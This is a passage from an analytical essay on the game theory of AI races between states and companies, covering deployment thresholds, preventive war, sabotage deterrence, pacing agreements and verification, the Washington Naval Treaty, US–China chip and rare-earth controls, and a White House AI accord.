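Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state that doesn't strike avoids the war, so only striking risks the cost of war. If π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, the threshold for a strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers, the threshold is 25, and it rises with D.

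The cancellation depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys at once, and no more safely than the state would have. If the rival would wait too, both could use the time to raise π. Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, shows that games of this kind can also have equilibria in which firms avoid preempting each other, which may leave both better off. Tan's result therefore applies to states that don't trust each other to wait, not to every race with a shared hazard.

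Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited accident that alerts governments to the danger, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if the accident only raises governments' estimate of D, but it would probably also make them less confident that deployment is safe. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the deployment threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20.

### When the follower keeps a domain

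Tan's formula allows the follower a larger share, S, of the prize. Because that share comes out of the leader's prize, it reduces the reward for leading and raises the reward for following. The threshold becomes I/(π(1 − 2S)), which in the example is 20.8 at S = 0.2 and 62.5 at S = 0.4. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would ever rush to deploy.

With opposed leads, what the follower keeps need not come from the leader. The following extension is unpublished. Suppose that each state has a secure lead in a domain of its own and that they compete to deploy first in another. Winning the contested domain while keeping its own is worth V to a state, and its own domain alone is worth φV. The leader then gets the whole of V if deployment is safe, the follower gets φV, and the threshold is

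I/(π(1 − φ)).

At φ = 0.4, it rises from 12.5 to 20.8. The harm from a disaster still cancels out, provided a disaster would hurt each state equally whoever caused it. On the earlier scale, φ corresponds to 1 − m, so states wait longer when the split loss is small.

However, the contested part of the prize is still worth 12.5 (60% of 20.8) when the states deploy. A retained domain delays the race only if it makes the contested domain a smaller part of what a state values. A large robotics industry wouldn't slow a race to AGI if AGI alone were worth more than 12.5.

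A retained domain also gives each state more to lose. If the domain is already worth φV before anyone deploys, and a disaster would destroy it, deploying beats the status quo only when 0.8V − 20 > 0.4V, or V > 50. The suicide region then runs from 20.8 to 50 instead of from 12.5 to 25. The states start to deploy at a higher value of V, but they deploy against their own interests over a wider range of values.

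In Tan's model, the risk is the same whoever deploys, so the follower can't protect its own domain by holding back, as it can in the two-domain safety model.

One secure domain may be enough to restrain both states for a while. Suppose one state has φ = 0.4 and the other has nothing to fall back on, so their thresholds are 20.8 and 12.5 respectively. Steg calls the times when both sides would rather lead than follow the "preemption region", which here begins at 20.8. Below that, the state without a secure domain can safely wait because its rival prefers to follow. But it has to know this, and a government may find it hard to judge how much a rival values its other industries.

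### How much a second mover would keep

The assumption that the follower gets almost nothing is hard to defend when the follower has nuclear weapons. In a chapter for Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and could never test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver its weapons in other ways.

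Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but can deter an invasion by far stronger states. If he is right, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A lead in AI would hardly convert into a nuclear advantage. The follower would keep at least its territory and government, though it could still lose markets, influence and disputed territory.

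*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also gives the second mover a positive payoff, since it can adopt a technology that another country developed. In its model, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although states may still choose to race. Both this model and Tan's depend on the difference between coming first and coming second, which is smaller when second place is valuable.

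### When each state trusts itself more

The loss from disaster, D, matters again if the two states differ in safety, and it can then speed up the race. Suppose a state believes that its own deployment would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With D = 50, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 5. If the follower keeps nothing, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. At D = 100 it falls to zero, so the state would deploy AGI however little it was worth, just to prevent the rival from doing so.

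Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. Both states can have it at once, because each may believe it is the more careful one. A retained domain weakens the effect but does not remove it. In the unpublished extension with φ = 0.4 and D = 50, the threshold rises from 6.25 to 9.6. A state that believed its rival was safer would instead wait longer. If it put its own safety at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8, it would wait until V reached 21.4, even without a retained domain.

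A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys also restores caution. Tan suggests that a developer could place money in escrow and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, an expected penalty has the same effect on timing as a higher investment cost. The deposit would have to be 2D, or 100 in the example, to delay deployment until the states jointly gained from it. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit twice as large as the damage from a global catastrophe, so this works better for serious but survivable accidents. Giving the follower a third of the prize would produce the same delay.

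### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Disabling a rival's project raises the older question of why states go to war instead of making a deal. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some division of the disputed goods that each prefers to war. Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006 explained how states may fail to agree on one even when they know each other's strength. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its greater power later. A declining state may therefore fight now, although both would prefer a deal that the rising state could be trusted to keep.

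Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. The stream of benefits is then worth 10. Each side loses 1 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything. A state with a 60% chance of winning today expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from fighting.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 20% next year, its rival could then get 8 − 1 = 7 by force, which is worth 6.3 today. The declining state can then get at most 3.7, even if it receives everything this year and the rival later demands no more than it could win in a war. It therefore prefers to fight now. If its chance fell only to 50%, the rival could secure 3.6 in today's terms, leaving up to 6.4, and the two sides could reach a bargain. The danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power, which many people expect from AGI.

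*Against racing to AGI* applies this reasoning to AI. If states believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack a rival's project, especially when the rival can't commit to not seeking domination. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider attacks by either side, since a state that reached AGI first might also use force to keep its advantage.

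Strategists usually call an attack "preemptive" when it comes just before an enemy's own, and "preventive" when a state fights now because it expects fighting later to be worse. Most proposals for attacking AI projects are preventive. In another chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller stresses that such attacks depend on what leaders believe about AGI. A government might strike to stop a decisive weapon that was never technically possible. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AGI improves its chances of success, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

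### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace, through a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and covertly degrading its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to make the bid.

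The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But sabotage under MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded, rather than punish an attack afterward as nuclear retaliation does. MAIM therefore depends on rivals noticing the project in time and being able to stop it.

A small, unpublished calculation shows how opposed leads affect this kind of deterrence. A bid for complete victory lowers a state's payoff by 0.1, whether or not it succeeds, and failure changes nothing else. If the alternative is a split outcome with m = 0.5, victory would gain the state 0.5, so rivals can deter the bid if their chance of stopping it is above 80%. At m = 0.2, a chance above 50% is enough. If the state would otherwise lose everything, with e = 1, they need a chance above 90%. A comfortable split makes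 deterrence easier because neither side would gain much from complete victory.

Critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI development without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable and that no clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. The lack of a threshold seems especially problematic for a rule against automated research, which would have to distinguish what labs already do from slightly faster work of the same kind.

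Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy, and Mueller points out that some methods are very cheap. A state might try them even if the chance of success is small. An AI project also depends on chips, power, software and people, so if some of these are protected, an attacker may just target another. These arguments make attempted sabotage plausible, but they don't show that it would stop a large project for long.

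IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that the United States could keep technical progress secret. It also notes that many influential people in China seem sceptical that language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). China might therefore know what an American lab was doing and still misjudge its significance. Tan finds that better monitoring lets a leader slow down while its rival is far behind, but that a laggard who sees the leader close to success may rush out an unsafe system.

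Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to keep the standoff stable, such as making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Vulnerable data centres may reassure a rival that it could still stop a bid for dominance. Mueller notes that this conflicts with ordinary defence, because a state can't make its facilities as safe as possible and also leave them easy enough to attack to reassure a rival.

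### Sabotage as the equilibrium

The basic model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, June 2026) treats the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, and both are harmed. This result is less hopeful than MAIM, under which states refrain from bidding for dominance because they expect sabotage.

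Illustrative numbers, which are not Root's, show why. Suppose that each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state therefore does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (4 rather than 3) or sabotages (2 rather than 0).

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and powerful new weapons from AGI breakthroughs. Each makes the competition less stable, even repeated play, which often makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control make it more stable, and could give both countries a reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous systems. A shared danger can support cooperation when one state's restraint reduces the risk, but in Tan's model it doesn't, so a larger shared disaster doesn't change the outcome.

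Opposed leads could change the basic game by giving each state a way to punish sabotage. For example, China could withhold refined materials, and the United States and its partners could withhold chips. In an extension of the illustrative game, retaliation lowers a saboteur's payoff by 1.5. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage remains one too, because a state whose rival sabotages gets 0.5 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does only if retaliation lowers the payoff by more than 2.

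Retaliation in another domain may work better than a response in kind. Mueller and two colleagues have warned that a state losing the AI race might gladly trade damage to its own AI projects for damage to the leader's. It would be less willing to risk an industry in which it was ahead. But the victim must know who attacked, which may be impossible after a subtle cyberattack. The victim must also be willing to escalate into a new domain, and the attacker may doubt that it is.

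### A closing window

A state that leads in robotics has less reason for restraint if it expects its rival's frontier models to erase that lead. If this will happen after T years, the state's loss will then rise from m to e. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, preventing this is worth

0.9ᵀ × (e − m).

This calculation is another unpublished extension. With e = 1 and m = 0.5, avoiding defeat is worth 0.36 if overtaking is three years away and 0.45 if it is one year away. A strike that is certain to stop the rival, at a cost of 0.4, would be worthwhile only in the second case.

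In the earlier catch-up example, overtaking took three years at a conversion rate of 0.25 and 15 years at a rate of 0.05. At the lower rate, preventing it would be worth only 0.10. A high conversion rate therefore gives the state that leads in robotics a stronger reason to attack, even though nobody has yet taken anything from it.

A small split loss makes rivals less eager to fight for a second domain, but it makes a state more eager to fight when it expects to lose its only domain, because it has more to lose. An arrangement that satisfies both sides can therefore become dangerous once one of them expects it to end. At m = 0.2, avoiding defeat one year ahead is worth 0.72.

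Even when the value of a strike is rising, there is reason to wait if it will work just as well later, because waiting postpones the losses from striking and leaves time for the forecast to prove wrong. The pressure to strike early comes from the fear that the opportunity will disappear. Suppose a strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2 and has a 90% chance of success. Three years before overtaking, its net value is 0.13. Waiting two years and then striking would be worth 0.17 in today's terms if the chance of success stayed the same, but only 0.06 if it fell to 60% because the rival had protected its facilities. Protecting facilities can therefore provoke an attack while the work is going on, even if it deters one afterwards.

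A strike that only delays the rival is worth much less. If the rival overtakes in three years instead of one, the benefit falls from 0.45 to about 0.09. Covert sabotage that has little downside might still be worthwhile, but a missile strike that risked a major war would be hard to justify.

The threat of retaliation also deters a state less the sooner that state expects to lose its lead. Suppose a strike would certainly work, but the victim might respond by destroying the attacker's robotics industry. If the attacker would lose its lead in robotics after T years without a strike, it is deterred only if the chance of retaliation is above 0.9ᵀ. That threshold is 21% when overtaking is 15 years away, 73% at three years and 90% at one.

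A state's incentive to strike first therefore depends partly on which domain it leads. New mines are slow to open, so China's position in critical materials looks safe from a short American lead in models, and China should still be able to retaliate by withholding those materials. A lead in robotics is less secure. If Chinese leaders expected American models to erase that lead within two or three years, they would have more reason to strike than if they expected to keep it.

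A rival might still decide not to strike. Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, obtain the results by espionage and then use them more effectively. Destroying the American project would destroy what China hoped to copy. Waiting is most attractive to a state that is good at adoption and manufacturing, because it expects to convert the leader's discoveries into gains in its own strong domains.

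States can also reduce the motive for attack by making defeat less severe. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. If these measures reduced e from 1 to 0.7, with m still at 0.5, avoiding defeat one year ahead would be worth 0.18 instead of 0.45.

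## Whether restraint and agreements hold

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei himself called for pacing in September. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the largest companies.

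The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 of when rivals would slow down voluntarily. Both models have two firms and one kind of capability.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can never restart. In the example that the paper uses to study slow detection and distrust, a firm with technology x and a rival with technology y earns profit at the rate

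exp(αx − βy),

so its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning.

If one firm stops, its rival gains α a year by continuing alone but risks losing everything at rate λ, so the rival also stops if λ is greater than α. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, this condition is enough to end the race, because either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow.

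Stopping first becomes less attractive the longer a rival takes to notice. Suppose, with time in years, that α = 0.5, β = 0.25, the discount rate is 10% and λ = 1, so that a year of development carries a 63% chance of disaster. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74. Stopping first is worth between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon the rival finds out. If that takes more than 15 years on average, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, is an equilibrium, but so is stopping together. If λ is 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years. Few AI companies could hide a complete stop for that long, so slow detection alone looks like a weak explanation for a race this dangerous.

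Distrust is a stronger one. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees, and that news of a stop takes two years on average. By the paper's formulas:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and endless racing by two willing firms becomes unlikely |

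At 50%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%. These thresholds are low because racing is much worse than stopping in the example.

Faster detection can also do harm. If firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other stopped, and it loses less by waiting if that proof arrives quickly. With an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, stopping together works when detection takes more than about 2.3 years. If detection takes between seven months and 2.3 years, nobody stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would follow so soon.

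### Pausing while the follower catches up

Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pause and restart whenever they like. Profit has the same form as before, with α larger than β. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g that is below the firms' top speed of 1. The hazard depends on D, the distance of the more capable firm above that threshold:

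λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

Here λ₀ is a jump in risk at the threshold, and φ is the part of the risk that grows with distance past it. A system already past the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up with it.

The results are easiest to see when φ is zero. If both firms slow from top speed to g, the growth of each firm's profit falls by (1 − g)(α − β), and both avoid the hazard λ₀. A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. If λ₀ is below the first amount, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and if it is above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. When φ isn't zero, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold equally valuable.

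With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The last column of the table shows how long the delay between building a system and revealing it can be before pacing is no longer possible. It uses the paper's formula for hidden progress with a discount rate of 3.

| Hazard, λ₀ | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | No | – |
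| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | No | Yes | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, an endless race would cause disaster after 1.1 units of time on average, so the longest tolerable delay in detecting cheating is a little over half that. A firm that cheats uses the delay to build a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too. An outside evaluator who reported on internal systems would shorten the delay. But with any delay at all, a race remains possible even at a hazard of 1.1.

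Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it has caught up, while the leader pauses or advances only as fast as safety does. Once the firms are level, they pace together. The leader gives up its lead to avoid a dangerous race, but it benefits only if the follower then slows down. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival draws level gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If safety work is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause at all.

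### A pacing strategy with two leaders

Both models have only one domain, so the calculations here are small unpublished extensions. In the profiles used earlier, (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), the first rival leads in domain A. If profit depends on the sum of each rival's capabilities, with α = 2 and β = 1 as before, the first rival earns 35% more than the second.

If only domain A is dangerous, the first rival has to pause there while the second catches up. The first rival's profit falls by a third and the second's more than doubles, so the first ends up earning 59% less than the second. If A were the only domain, the two would have ended up level. Because the first rival has given up its lead in the only domain where it was ahead, it can be expected to ask for something in B in return.

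Whether the first rival needs compensation for pausing depends on the payoffs. In this profit formula, a fixed gap in B multiplies a firm's profit by the same factor whether it races or paces in A, so the cutoffs don't change and pausing is worthwhile without a side payment. That could change if the rival is a state that cares about rank, because it would count falling behind as a loss in itself. It could also change if leads convert, because the first rival would then lose its future gains in B as well. At the earlier conversion rate of 0.25, it would have drawn level in B after three years, which it can't do once its lead in A is gone.

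Catching up also makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. In the two-domain safety model, the leader's safety in A was its lead divided by the split loss, or 0.8. If the agreement failed after the follower had caught up, the lead would be zero and so would the safety level. Freezing both programmes in A would preserve the gap and avoid this problem, but the follower would have to accept staying behind.

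When both domains are dangerous, each rival has to pause in the domain where it leads. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.7 in both domains, and the leader's capability is 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. If safety advances raise the threshold by 0.1 a year, the A leader has to wait two years and the B leader one. An inspector who averaged each rival's two capabilities would get 0.7 and 0.65 and wrongly conclude that neither had crossed the threshold.

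Restraint can also hold in one domain and fail in the other, since the hazard, the speed of safety work and the rewards may differ between them. A race in B then weakens the reasons for restraint in A, because both firms may lose everything anyway. The effect is small unless the danger in B is extreme. In an example from the paper with an effective hazard of 0.9 in A, pacing in A breaks down only if a constant hazard from B reaches about 3.5. *Racing to Ruin* describes a similar "nothing left to lose" effect for firms that already face severe background risk.

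### Why a frontrunner may want to stop and a laggard may not

The model by Roussel and colleagues offers another view of the leader's interest. Two states each choose to pause, which is fully safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe, C, can be larger than the value of winning. Four situations follow:

- In "safe harmony", both states pause.
- In "preemption", both race.
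- In "trust", each would pause if it could rely on the other to do the same.
- In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion occurs because a lead has opposite effects on the two sides. The table uses a simplified version of the model to show how bad a catastrophe must be before each state pauses, if the other does too. In this version, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, the loser gets nothing, racing adds 0.15 to a state's score, and technological uncertainty is 0.1.

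| Frontrunner's lead | Frontrunner pauses if C is above | Laggard pauses if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | Always pauses | 4.1 |

A frontrunner with a lead of 0.4 wins 98% of the time without rushing, so rushing would only add danger. The laggard wins 2% of the time if it is careful and 8% if it rushes.

With opposed leads, each state leads in one domain and trails in the other. If C is 2 and the leads are 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B, each state pauses where it leads and rushes where it trails. If the two domains count separately, both states benefit from agreeing not to rush where they trail. The A leader gains 0.081 in A and gives up 0.053 in B, while the B leader gains 0.190 in B and gives up 0.024 in A. In A alone, the laggard would gain nothing from such a promise. The deal still needs enforcing, because each state would do better by rushing in its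 weak domain while the other kept its word.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, which would make a moratorium more stable. Their evidence is mostly open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of how the leaders of two rival states weigh that harm against falling behind.

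### Trading restraint across domains

A state could also offer to hold back where it leads if its rival does the same. In the profit example, a one-sided pause in A moved the first rival from 35% ahead to 59% behind. If the second rival also paused in B until the first caught up, the two would end up level.

Bargaining over several issues may make it easier to learn what the other side wants. Robert Trager, who also co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, argued in *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (2011) that private talks between adversaries can be informative when they cover more than one issue. If chips are the only issue, a government always gains by exaggerating how much it cares about them. If rare earths are also under negotiation, saying that chips matter most suggests that rare earths matter less, and the other side may hold firm on those. That risk makes the claim about chips easier to believe.

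Comparing the concessions is harder. Suppose each rival gives up its whole lead and judges the result by its own weights. The break-even weight on A is the same 43% as before, so the A leader gains only if it puts less weight than that on A, and the B leader only if it puts more. But rivals often lead in a domain because they value it. If the A leader puts 60% on A and the B leader puts 30% there, the A leader loses 0.12 from the exchange and the B leader loses 0.09. They would accept it only if each valued the reduction in danger more than its loss.

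Concessions also differ in how easily each side can check and reverse them. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but a training method is harder to check because it fits on a small disk. A government can reimpose an export rule in a day, but nobody can take back a published discovery. When rivals trade concessions in different domains, one side may therefore give up something permanent in return for something temporary.

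### How long the injured side has to respond

An agreement deters cheating only if the other side can find out and react in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this time the response window and asks what happens to it during a pause. In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader halts and the follower keeps going, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

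In a mutual pause, both sides stop capability research, so neither side's capability changes and the gap between them stays the same. But their computing power continues to double every six months, and a secret programme that starts later can use more of it, so the window shrinks.

Gan then works out how much monitoring the agreement needs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, and 1 in an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32%, since

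0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the window is w months, this requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's window in months | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
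|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff from the agreement is below the 1 that each country would get from racing, so the agreement is no longer self-sustaining. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If each country also commits to equal safety research and lets the other verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

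Followers catch up faster when rivals are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. A state that leads in chips but trails in models may be in a similar position, with a modest gap to close and plenty of computing power to close it.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, restarting is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and at the baseline cost an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Deterring cheating also does not ensure that it would fail. At the minimum level of monitoring,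 68% of attempts would succeed if anyone made them.

A lead in a second domain could make an agreement last longer, because it gives the injured side a response that doesn't depend on winning the race in the first. In an unpublished extension of Gan's example, the leader in frontier models also controls a material the follower needs, and cutting off supplies lowers the follower's payoff from a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.9. The window then has to be only 4.3 months, and the agreement lasts until about month 31. The threat is a weaker deterrent if the follower expects its new models to help it replace the material, which again depends on the conversion rate.

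### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known attempt to restrain competition in one domain among several is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. To make these figures comparable, the treaty defined a "standard displacement" that left out fuel. Capital ships are large and take years to build, so a rival had time to notice a serious breach.

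The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty included a bargain across domains. Japan accepted 60% of the American tonnage instead of the 70% it had wanted. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. The two concessions could not be measured in the same unit, but both were easy to observe.

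The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. The navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference at Geneva failed to agree on cruisers in 1927, partly because Britain wanted many small ones and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

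Restraint in one domain also directly contributed to growth in another. The treaty let the United States and Japan convert unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, including the *Lexington* and the *Akagi*, and carriers later mattered more in the Pacific war than the battleships it had limited.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on capital ships saved a great deal of money for over a decade. Countries raced to build cruisers instead, but that race was cheaper than the one it replaced. The effect of a cap on training frontier AI models would depend on where the freed researchers and chips went. The cap would probably reduce the shared hazard if they went into warehouse robots, but it might not if they went into cyber weapons.

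### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China used their leads against each other in 2025. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. The same month, the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Talks in Geneva and London eased the dispute, and in July Nvidia said it expected to resume H20 sales.

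The second round went further. On 29 September, the United States extended its export blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign products that contain even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl.

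China's April licensing rules and the main American chip controls stayed in force. In December, Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing such sales. Both governments had set their suspensions to run until 10 November 2026, and neither had promised anything beyond that date.

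The episode supports the idea that a lead in one domain can restrain a rival in another. China had no comparable lead in chips, but its control of refining gave the United States a reason to withdraw a rule within weeks. However, the two sides restrained their use of trade controls, not their AI development. Neither agreed to slow that development or make it safer, and the sale of better chips would tend to speed up China's progress.

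The truce also lacked a common measure for tariffs, blacklists and mineral licences, like the one standard displacement provided for warships, so each government could judge for itself whether the other was honouring the spirit of the deal. An official who approves licences slowly, for example, may be cheating or may just have a backlog. Both sides have also used the truce to reduce their dependence on each other, which will weaken the threats that produced it. This is happening slowly, but one side could move faster and leave the other exposed.

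### The White House Accord

The United States has tried a narrower kind of agreement among its own companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls for frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", and it leaves room for later federal legislation.

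It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could reduce the danger by making labs take more care, though in Gan's model they reduce it much less than a common limit on speed does.

A pledge on speed would bring its full benefit only if it covered every developer. In Gan's model, when a single lab slows to the pace that is best for all labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. All six signatories are American, so even a binding limit on them would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Chinese developers lag by about three months in open-weight models, half the six-month gap that Gan assumes between countries.

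The audits might still make later pacing easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals sustain restraint more easily when they learn about each other's internal systems before release. Auditors could provide that information by giving rivals a measure of each lab's most capable internal model. Reports that went only to a company's own board would improve its precautions, but its competitors would still not know whether it was racing. Nvidia's signature could matter because its chips are easier to count than a lab's ideas, and records of where they go would help anyone checking a limit on training.
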